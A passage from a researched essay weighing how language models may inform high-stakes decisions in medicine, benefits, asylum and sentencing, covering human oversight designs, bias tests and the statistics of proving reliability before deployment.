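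London's version of the position is consistent with this arithmetic, because he asks for trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. The example refutes the claim that accuracy is enough, but not the claim that benefit is enough. Paul Humphreys objects that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. This objection is harder to meet, and *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) tries to answer it. An expected-harm calculation can include such errors if someone knows how often they occur, but a trial with 1,000 patients may not contain any.

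### Which patients, and which users?

A good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. This disagreement suggests that a Danish hospital could not simply rely on the American record, though it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

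Reliability also depends on the user. Schmidt and Blatt imagine a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They also argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. Holders of the measured-benefit view can accept both points by approving a model only for stated patients and trained users, but then each new combination of patients and users needs its own evidence.

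Average results can also hide losses for one group, as Ferrario and colleagues warn. Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients who speak the local language and 100 who don't, and mishandles 10% of each group. A model cuts the error rate to 6% in the larger group but doubles it to 20% in the smaller one. Total errors fall from 100 to 74, so the trial looks like a success.

The natural reply is that the clinic should measure the groups separately and use the model only for the 900, which would bring the total down to 64. In this case the same policy is fair and gives good results. Fairness and good results may conflict when staff cannot tell in advance which group a patient belongs to, and a small group may lose out unnoticed if nobody measures its results separately. Someone then has to decide whether a gain for most patients justifies a loss for the rest, which no measurement can settle.

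### Decisions with no agreed answer

Every calculation so far depends on someone eventually being able to tell a right decision from a wrong one. A scan can show whether Ms Alder was bleeding. The Swedish employment service can find out whether a jobseeker found work within six months, but no later event will show whether he deserved support.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a substitute for cases like this. They test whether a model's choice between two options stays the same under four kinds of change:

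- repeating the question
- changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the options
- making the case more specific
- moving to a broader or related case

A recommendation that changes under either of the first two tests gets no warrant, meaning no support for relying on it. One that passes those two but fails the third gets conditional warrant, one that fails only the fourth gets basic warrant, and one that passes all four gets strong warrant. On 100 questions covering 22 topics, people tended to agree with each other more when the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The association held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six.

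This helps weed out advice that depends on wording or luck. But a model could favour applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods in every version of a question, and people who shared the prejudice would agree with it. Vardi and Sedoc themselves distinguish warrant from correctness. An agency might do better to measure consequences that most people care about, such as how many refusals are overturned on appeal or how many families fall into debt. If it cannot find such a measure, it has no measured benefit, and so no reason under this position to use the model.

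### What evidence would count against the position

A deployment is unjustified by this position's own standard if it does more harm than the best realistic alternative. The general claim that measured benefit is enough is harder to refute, but researchers could test it by pairing opaque and interpretable systems that had done equally well in trials and following them for several years in new hospitals. If the opaque systems failed more often or more seriously, a good trial result would be weaker evidence of benefit for a system whose steps nobody could follow, and interpretability would be part of that evidence. If both kinds performed equally well, critics would have to argue from what institutions owe the people they make decisions about rather than from safety.

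## The case for a language model that advises while a person decides

Most current policy allows a language model to inform a high-risk decision if a competent person makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ (2026). The American Medical Association took the same view in June 2026. Its announcement, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, also opposes letting insurers use AI in place of a doctor's review. Oleksandr Balanutsa, a former deputy defence minister of Ukraine, applies the idea to war. He told a panel that AI can be "a counselor, an advisor" but cannot make the decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026).

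Some early supporters of leaving the decision to a person argued that the models weren't good enough to make it. Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Walking a Tightrope*, tested models up to GPT-3.5 on legal and medical tasks, judged them not yet suitable for high-risk use and wanted users to keep final control. Models have improved so much since then that the case for leaving the decision to a person now needs reasons that would hold even if the model were nearly always right.

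The advisory position also needs a line between advising and acting. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale. At the first two levels, the system gives information or advice. At the third, it prepares an action, such as an order for a scan, which goes ahead only if a person authorises it for that patient. At the fourth, it acts within set limits without asking about each case, and at the fifth, it manages care and adapts as it goes. The advisory position stops at the third level, though even there a doctor can authorise a finished order with one click.

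### Why a person should decide

A person may know things that the model does not. Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, who heads Dubai's health authority, imagines a doctor asking a man whether he has chest pain. The man says no and means it, or says no with a look that suggests otherwise, or says no and his wife complains that he is in denial again. A transcription tool would record the same "no" each time, Alsheikh-Ali said in a talk covered by Gulf News' *Dubai’s health chief*. (A good one would presumably record the wife too.)

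This advantage varies. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of the governance of medical AI falls to a clinician who "presumably knows the patient". Ruth Alder's doctor at the walk-in clinic has never met her, while the model has her sixty-page file. But the doctor can ask her what she takes for her heart and notice that she is slow to answer.

A person can also answer for the decision. *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* (The National, 2026) points out that someone whose request an agency declines wants to know who decided and who can reconsider. People do not always give their real reasons, as Berman's example of the caseworker who secretly suspected fraud showed, but an appeal body can question a caseworker, compare her answers with her notes and hold her to account if she lied.

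Finally, a person can refuse a recommendation. An article in The National describes a hypothetical applicant who missed a deadline because he was in hospital. The software applies the policy correctly and recommends rejection. A caseworker could make an exception, but in the article she doesn't, because she has accepted so many sound recommendations that she no longer notices when one needs her judgement. Speakers at the panel that Khaleej Times covered described operators who delayed intercepting an incoming threat because there were civilians below. An Emirati official there said response teams often had 90 seconds to act, which is enough time to refuse but hardly enough to check the evidence.

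### From "in the loop" to "in command"

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, that human review in health care offers more symbolic reassurance than protection. Work pressures stop clinicians from questioning outputs properly, and heavy patient loads in poorer countries often make constant review unrealistic. A single reviewer may also miss harms that fall on particular groups. Ms Alder's doctor might notice one missing medicine, but cannot tell from one file that the summariser omits medicines more often for patients whose records came from abroad. Abulibdeh and colleagues would keep the clinician involved, treat the AI's output as one input to the discussion and give communities the power to suspend harmful systems.

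"Human-in-command" proposals address part of this problem by giving people authority over the whole system. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) discuss this model alongside the human-in-the-loop model, in which a person takes part in each decision, and the human-on-the-loop model, in which a person watches the system and can step in. Kabata and Thaldar's *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings* describes a human in command as controlling the system's overall activity, including when and how to deploy it.

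An October 2026 article from the World Economic Forum argued for having a language model advise while a person decides. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* summarises its advice: map where failures can occur, detect uncertainty, match safeguards to the risk, send consequential cases and the right evidence to a person, and learn from outcomes. Knight's article, which the company CureIS Healthcare produced, applies the idea to health insurers, whose reviewers may face thousands of recommendations a day and approve many of them in batches. In Knight's version, people write the rules and handle the exceptions, while software settles the clear cases.

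So a system can have a human in command even though no person decides most of its cases. That goes beyond the third level of Liu and Liu's scale, and if the software wrongly treats a patient's claim as clear, a reviewer may never see it. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* avoids this gap by asking for people to be involved at four points. At Ms Alder's clinic, doctors and patients would help design the summariser, a committee would approve it for particular uses, the treating doctor would make each decision, and somebody would keep auditing the results. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) likewise calls for doctors to decide for individual patients and to help define where human oversight remains essential.

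### Four designs for the same decision

How much the doctor contributes depends on what the software requires her to do. The table compares four designs in Ms Alder's case, first when the model finds the warfarin that the doctor has overlooked, and then when the model misses it.

| Design | What the doctor does | The model finds the warfarin | The model misses the warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a recommendation | Accepts or rejects the advice | She sees "scan" and probably agrees | She sees "discharge" and has to think of a reason to refuse |
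| Decide first | Records a plan, then sees the model's view | She has written "discharge" and has to be willing to change it | If she asked about medicines she has written "scan", and may let the model change her mind |
| Warning only | Works as usual unless a warning appears | A warning interrupts her | She sees no warning |
| Weigh evidence | Picks a plan and reads the points for and against it | Warfarin appears among the points against discharge | The list omits it, and she has to notice |

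Approving a software recommendation takes the least time. The weakness of this approach, according to the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), is that the software has already filtered the evidence, ranked the options and set the default before anyone clicks "approve".

A doctor who decides before seeing the model's advice has to form her own view, so the model saves her little work. In experiments, deciding first has slightly reduced over-reliance, though users disliked it. A hospital that keeps both the first plan and the final one can also count how often the model's advice changed a doctor's mind and check whether the change was for the better.

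A warning-only tool, such as one that clinics in Kenya have tried, does not interrupt the doctor most of the time, but it is hard to decide how readily it should warn. Suppose doctors write 1,000 plans, of which 20 are wrong, and the tool flags 80% of the wrong plans and 10% of the right ones. It produces 16 correct warnings and 98 false alarms. Only about one warning in seven is correct, so a busy doctor may start dismissing the warnings. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the 20 wrong plans.

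### Miller's hypothesis-driven decision support

The fourth design comes from Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), which describes two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision support software resembles Bluster, and Miller wants it to resemble Prudence.

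Miller bases this argument on research into how people make decisions. People faced with something puzzling form a few hypotheses, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the best. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing their attention on one answer. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The trainees who did best reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

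Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without choosing among them. The doctor selects one, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool then lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, its scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can examine another diagnosis in the same way, including one that the tool rates as unlikely, and makes the final decision herself.

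This is also why Miller doubts that an interpretable model amounts to decision support. A decision-maker needs help identifying options, foreseeing their possible outcomes, judging how likely those outcomes are and how they would affect people, and making trade-offs. She also needs to understand the tool, and an interpretable model mainly helps with that. Mr Lund's surgeon can see how the formula reached its prediction for surgery, but she has to compare surgery with physiotherapy herself.

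The point is sound, but it does not refute Rudin's argument, because a readable formula could supply the evidence in a tool like Miller's. Miller's design also does not do everything on his list, since he accepts that it would not help people work out what matters to those affected.

Miller offers a proposal and a simple prototype, but no trial showing that doctors decide better with it. He reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. This is weak support for his approach because they were choosing between descriptions, and people tend to like more demanding designs less when they have to use them. Miller admits that users may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with time to explore the options, so it would be of little use in a 90-second missile alert.

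The doctor could ask a language model what in Ms Alder's file counts against sending her home. The answer is more likely to mention the warfarin than a general summary would be. But a language model can write a plausible case for almost anything, so the number of reasons it lists for or against sending her home would mean little.

### Shneiderman on automation and control

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do best, as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recounts. Later researchers placed automation on a single scale from full human control to full machine control, which implied that more of one meant less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that human control and automation are separate dimensions, and that a system can have a lot of both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure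 automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture, previews it and can change the settings. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver almost no control, because it has to act faster than a person can. A piano has little automation and gives the player a lot of control.

On this view, a clinic can have a useful model and still keep the doctor in charge. She would have more control over the file than she would with a stack of paper, because software could read all sixty pages, link each statement to its source, let her correct the list of medicines and then update its advice.

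The camera shows that the combination is possible, but a photographer sees a bad picture at once and can take another. Ms Alder's doctor may never hear about a missed bleed, so an override button alone gives the doctor much less control than the photographer has.

### The conditions

Supporters of the advisory position generally say that the person deciding must have time, training, independent access to the evidence and the authority to overrule the system. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary with a slightly different list of requirements: time, authority, knowledge of the system and a practical ability to intervene.

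Time is the condition an organisation is most likely to cut. If a summariser saves a doctor ten minutes per patient and the clinic fills that time with more patients, she has none of it left to open the file.

Training has to maintain people's own expertise as well as teach them the software. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as AI takes over more of the work, reviewers lose their first-hand knowledge of it and become less able to catch mistakes. The American Medical Association therefore wants medical education to preserve doctors' independent expertise. A hospital could have doctors handle some cases without the model, much as The National suggests rotating staff between roles.

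Independent access means the doctor can check the facts without going through the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says she must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and carry on safely when the system is unavailable. If she sees only the model's summary, her decision will rest on any mistakes it contains.

The person deciding must be able to use their authority in practice. A doctor who may overrule the model but has to justify every disagreement to a manager will probably disagree less often. Permission to order a scan is also of little use if the scanner is unavailable when the doctor needs it. *Beyond Automation* adds that clinicians need a way to escalate a case, and warns that without such conditions the machine may still lead the process even when a human is formally in the loop.

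### How many errors does the person have to catch?

Suppose the model's advice is wrong in a share e of cases. The person catches and corrects a share c of the wrong advice, but also overrules a share f of the right advice. Together they get this share of cases wrong:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The person improves on the model alone only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Take a doctor who catches 60% of wrong advice and overrules 2% of right advice. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, she brings the error rate down to 3.9%. If a better model is wrong in only 1%, the same doctor raises it to about 2.4%. (This treats all errors as equally harmful.)

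Tests have already found something similar. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) reports that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. Such tests usually present a written case, so the doctor cannot use what she would learn from seeing the patient. Supporters could also accept some extra errors so that someone is accountable for the decision. In the example, that would mean about 14 more errors per 1,000 patients, and supporters would have to explain to those patients why this was worth it.

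Some evidence from practice is more encouraging. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a study of more than 32,000 scans, in which radiologists overrode an approved AI tool about 2% of the time, or roughly 640 times. They were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases, and they caught hundreds of blood clots that the tool alone would have missed. These radiologists could examine the scans themselves, whereas a caseworker reading a summary cannot examine the evidence behind it.

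However, the tool was not a language model, and the figures cover only disagreements. When a radiologist and the tool both missed a clot, there was no override to count, so the share of the tool's errors that radiologists caught is unknown. The advisory position depends on that share because it assumes that people with enough time, training, evidence and authority will catch enough of a model's errors, including those in advice that looks right.

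## The case that some decisions should not use a language model at all

Some critics would keep language models out of certain decisions even if the models were almost always right and a competent person had the final say. Most of their examples are uses of state power over individuals, such as detention before trial, deportation and the refusal of benefits. They argue that the state owes people real reasons for its decisions, that it should not judge one person by patterns found in other people, and that it cannot undo some mistakes.

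Published recommendations usually stop short of rejecting language models entirely. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, advises governments to "never rely solely" on systems that include language models for pretrial risk assessment, social services or immigration status. This wording still allows a model to advise an official. Much of the report concerns languages with little training text, in which a model might misread a visa application. Newer models handle more languages well, so an argument for never using them in these decisions needs other grounds.

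### Reasons from someone who can defend them

Suppose a model rates an asylum seeker's account as not credible, and an official refuses her claim. The refusal letter says her dates were inconsistent. If the dates led to the refusal, she can explain them on appeal. But if the rating came from something else in her interview, and the official noticed the dates only when writing the letter, she will spend her appeal explaining dates that didn't affect the decision.

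A model's own account of its reasons may not help a person understand its decision. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of immigration choices, reports a small example. When asked, GPT-3.5 replied that choosing an applicant by gender would be discrimination, but in a choice experiment the GPT models slightly preferred women, as people did.

A future model might explain its ratings faithfully, but Ms Aziz would still need someone who could answer for the decision. An official who accepts a rating she could not have reached herself can repeat the model's grounds to an appeal judge but cannot defend them. This objection does not rule out every use. If the model flags a contradiction on page 31 of the transcript, the official can read the page, put the point to Ms Aziz and adopt it as her own reason for the decision.

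*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) adds that giving people a real right to challenge a decision uses up much of the time that automation saves, because they need to see the data about them, understand how the system used it and reach somebody who can correct it. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often on the basis of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. The algorithm was not a language model, but using one to write fluent refusal letters would not have corrected the data.

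### Judging one person by patterns in others

Nicholas and Bhatia imagine a housing agency that screens applications with a language model. If the model learned anti-Muslim bias from its training text, it might reject more Muslim applicants, even though nothing they had done counted against them. The objection also applies to associations that are accurate on average. Young men may commit more crimes than older men, but that is a poor reason to keep a particular young man in jail.

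Wang and colleagues develop a related objection to what they call predictive optimization: using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, and so do the Swedish jobseeker system and Rudin's readable three-rule list. Making a formula readable therefore does not answer the objection, though Wang and colleagues agree that it makes decisions easier to challenge. They identify seven flaws:

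- A good prediction can lead to a bad decision. Setting a higher bail because a defendant looks risky may make him more likely to reoffend.
- The data may measure the wrong thing. Courts want to know about crimes, but the records show arrests, and police arrest some groups more readily.
- The training data may not match the place of use. In some areas that used one American pretrial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data, so courts detained too many people.
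- People's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS did no better than volunteers with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
- If groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot give them equal rates of false alarms.
- Proper appeals cost time and money.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores.

Wang and colleagues examined eight systems and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each. They conclude that anyone who wants to use such a system should have to show why it avoids these flaws, instead of leaving campaigners to prove harm each time. The required standard rises when the consequences are severe, when the decision imposes a burden, and when the person cannot go to another decision-maker, all of which are true of detention before trial.

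The main objection is that these systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their sellers promise. The version published in 2024 describes this as a failure "on its own terms". This is not quite an argument that accuracy can never be enough, since a much better predictor would answer part of it. But a court would still not know from the prediction whether bail, supervision or a reminder to attend would do the most good.

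The argument also applies more directly to some uses of language models than to others. A court that asked a model whether a defendant would reoffend, and acted on the answer, would be doing roughly what Wang and colleagues describe. A model that rates Ms Aziz's credibility is closer to what they call automating judgement, because it draws on how people have written about similar cases. They treat this as a separate practice, in which a model can reproduce the prejudices of the people whose judgements it learned from.

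Every judgement relies on generalisations, such as a caseworker's belief that people remember the date of their own arrest. Critics of learned associations can accept this, but they want Ms Aziz to be told the generalisation and be able to explain why it does not fit her, for instance because she was in hospital at the time. This is possible only if somebody knows which generalisation was used.

### Testing models for discrimination

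Researchers can at least measure whether a model treats groups differently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested the company's model Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions that people might one day give it, including parole, work visas and welfare benefits. They used a language model to write a paragraph-long description of each decision, with "yes" always the better answer for the person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability p that Claude 2.0 gave to "yes".

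They compared each group with a white man of 60, whose probability we can call p₀. The discrimination score was, in effect, the average of

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were smaller when only a name suggested the person's race. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The new answers still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

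Tamkin and colleagues wrote that doing well on their test would not be "sufficient grounds" for using a model in these high-risk decisions. Real cases involve long files and conversations, and the test did not cover how officials respond to the model's advice. They also warned that having a person in an advisory role is not enough protection by itself.

Later researchers found problems with the test. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five of the 70 scenarios broke the assumptions behind the analysis, and that the prompts contained thousands of spelling errors. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem, that almost any change of wording can alter a model's answer. They repeated the test on two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In the larger version,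 changing "white" to "Black" raised the score by 1.00. But rewording the prompt to a similar extent, without changing its meaning, also changed the answers, and none of the 14 comparisons between groups showed a significantly larger effect than rewording did.

This result doesn't show that the model is unbiased. The comparison measured how much answers changed, not whether they changed in a consistent direction, so it could miss a steady preference for one group. The same method did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. A parole applicant also has little reason to be reassured that his race affects the answer no more than rephrasing does.

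Tests closer to real casework have also found bias. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch benefits agency UWV to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch, using scenarios adapted from Anthropic's. Both models generally favoured women, younger people and African Americans. GPT-3.5 tended to disfavour people with a Turkish background, a group that an American test would not have included. The most effective instruction against bias narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by only 27% on average. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found that bias by nationality was greater in languages other than English, and that asking a model to reason step by step often made it worse.

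In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on sentencing. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial, to produce 177,100 versions. They found inconsistency and bias across the models, and newer models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges tended to be more biased, possibly because they had also learned the judges' biases. If so, a higher accuracy score would be a reason to suspect more bias.

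The best current models are newer than any of these, so their developers could fairly ask for fresh tests. Passing those tests would answer the charge that a model discriminates between the groups tested, but the model could still assess Ms Aziz using a pattern unrelated to race, age or gender.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, it can pay the money it owes later, although the family may have lost its home by then. If it wrongly deports someone whose government then kills them, an appeal is useless, and the agency may never learn of the mistake.

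Suppose a country deports 50,000 people a year. If one deportation in 1,000 leads to a death that a correct decision would have prevented, 50 people die each year. If the public would accept at most one such death a year, the rate of fatal errors must be no higher than 1 in 50,000, and a trial of 1,000 cases with no deaths would be far too small to show that. On this argument, an agency should not use a system unless it can show that the system meets the required standard. Some opponents of AI in military targeting make a similar argument about strikes on civilians.

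No agency has shown that its human officials meet such a standard either, so the argument cannot favour people over models without a further reason, such as people's ability to explain their decisions. It does support slower procedures, second opinions and appeals that finish before anyone boards a plane.

The case against using a language model is also stronger for some uses than others. A model that recommends removing an asylum seeker can help to cause a death. A model that can only send a planned removal back for review cannot directly contribute to one, though officials may check less carefully if they expect the model to catch their mistakes. Wrong decisions to grant asylum are also easier to reverse than wrong removals, so a government might let a model help with approvals but not with refusals.

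### Human officials also decide badly

British asylum work offers plenty of support for the reply that people discriminate and give poor reasons. In 2025 a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 had too little evidence behind them and were "likely to be incorrect". Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions reached the higher quality bands, against a target of 75%. More than 80% of decision-makers thought that two hours was too short for a thorough interview. *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a polemical blog post by therandomarchivist, reports these figures from the borders inspector. The sample of 47 was small and contained only grants, so it provides no direct evidence about wrongful refusals.

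This is a problem for anyone who defends human decisions by saying that officials give real reasons. A rushed caseworker who copies a standard paragraph into a refusal letter gives Ms Aziz no more to argue with than a model would. But the figures also suggest remedies that need no model, such as longer interviews and better training. Wang and colleagues make the same point about courts, which could help defendants attend their hearings instead of jailing those who software predicts will miss them. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its problems unfixed or cause other serious harm.

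A ban may also be hard to enforce. Inspectors found that asylum staff had misused ChatGPT and Copilot in decision letters and interviews, according to *Großbritannien*, an article in the Austrian political magazine ZurZeit.

### What a ban on recommendations would miss

Britain's Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which staff with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review each transcript. Quality checks found a similar share of sound decisions with and without the tool. The pilot had too few cases to test for different effects on every group.

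In the pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the results describe the tool combined with a full human check. The tool went into regular use in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that experts checked only 0.3% of summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed (about 22%). Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary.

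The Home Office replies that the tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), added that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. If they do, a summary mainly refreshes their memory, which is how some staff in the pilot used it. But the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so it matters whether staff were finding their place faster or reading less. Lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that parts of this use are probably unlawful, including the failure to tell claimants about it, according to Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*.

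Group bias may be a smaller problem in summaries. Huijzer and Chen had their models summarise the same texts with different personal details, masked those details in the summaries, and then asked for decisions based on the summaries. The differences between groups almost disappeared. However, their texts averaged only 120 words, and this test would not detect a summariser that drops important facts equally often for everyone.

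### Where the line could go in an asylum case

The Home Office draws its line between assisting and deciding. A better line would depend on whether the official still examines the evidence herself and whether the claimant can challenge what the model contributed. Applied to Ms Aziz's case, it might look like this:

| Role | Main danger | Condition for use |
|---|---|---|
| Find the policy on her country | It misses or misstates a policy | The official opens the original document |
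| Extract dates and places | It records one wrongly | Each item links to the transcript, and she can correct it |
| Summarise her interview | It omits a fact that would change the result | The official reads the transcript, and Ms Aziz sees the summary |
| Rate her credibility or recommend refusal | Nobody can give the actual grounds | No use |
| Draft the refusal letter | It supplies reasons that the official did not have | The official records her reasons first |
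| Check a refusal before removal | Its silence reassures the official | It can delay a removal but never approve one |

Extraction is the easiest of these jobs to check. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used language models to extract facts from Canadian refugee rulings, with human checks. Two models disagreed about the outcome in only one of 555 rulings. They disagreed more often about whether a claim involved gender, for example when a sexual assault in custody was part of a political case. Agreement between models does not prove that either is right. A caseworker's mistake would also be more serious than one in this study, because it could send someone home to danger rather than distort a statistic.

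A court could divide sentencing in a similar way. A model might find the relevant guideline or check that the judge had counted time already served, while the judge chose the sentence without seeing a suggested number. For asylum, the main drawback is the condition on summaries, because an office that meets it may save much less than 23 minutes per case.

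## Whether reliability can be shown before deployment

Before a clinic uses a language model, it has no record of how the model performs there, so it has to rely on tests. The tests should measure the model's reliability, meaning how often it performs acceptably under stated conditions of use, including when the same case is repeated or reworded. Even if the model passes every test, the strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of tests.

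### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails in a share p of cases, and that a tester draws n cases at random from those the model will meet. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester wants to know how high p could still be. By convention, she rules out any value of p that would have made a clean run less likely than 1 in 20. The highest value left is the one for which

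(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. So 300 tests without a failure support a rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if the model fails once. Showing that a model meets the limit discussed earlier, one fatal error in 50,000 deportations, would take 150,000 cases without a fatal error, or three years of deportations in that invented country.

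Most published tests are much smaller. In 2025, 98 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, before seeing a doctor. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. By the statistical rule of three (3/98), the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes judging a model by the hardest test on which it scores 100%. Its tests have 100 to 274 questions, so even after a perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 to 3%, depending on the test.

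Showing that a model is unreliable takes far fewer tests than showing that it is reliable. A model that fails in 5% of cases will more likely than not fail at least once in 14 tests.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because they wanted flight-control software to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. To show this by the rule of three, one test machine would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. Having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote would not solve the problem, because the calculation would assume that the versions fail independently, and nobody could test that assumption to the required level either.

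Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that if there is no other evidence about a program, and it has run for t hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Likewise, a model that has handled 1,000 cases without error has roughly an even chance of doing the same for the next 1,000.

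Few clinical decisions need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But if Ruth Alder's clinic sees 20 head injuries a week, it would take almost 29 years to record even 30,000 cases without a failure. Five hundred clinics of that size using the same system could collect that many cases in three weeks, provided that somebody found out what happened to every patient.

### What breaks the calculation

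The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the test. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* reports that a British team tried five free chatbots on seven invented patients with signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The team presented the results at a conference in 2026. When the simulated patients accepted the advice to see a doctor, the chatbots kept recommending a doctor in all 350 conversations. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.9%. When the same patients played down their symptoms and resisted tests, the chatbots kept recommending a doctor in only 225 of 350 conversations, a failure rate of 36%. With one of these patients, who had fallen asleep at the wheel, they did so only 32% of the time.

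Dependent errors also weaken the evidence. A tester could turn 300 case files into 30,000 tests by rewording each one 100 times. If the model's failures depend entirely on the case and not on the wording, these amount to only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. With m versions of each case and a correlation r between results on the same case, n tests are worth roughly

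n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. In this example, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 30,000 tests to about 2,750.

Strong dependence between errors does occur in current models. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked several models 226 questions about satellite images, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in about 89% of single attempts, but it got 20 questions wrong all three times. Errors that were independent across attempts would probably have produced no such questions. A majority vote over the three attempts would therefore have raised its score by only one percentage point.

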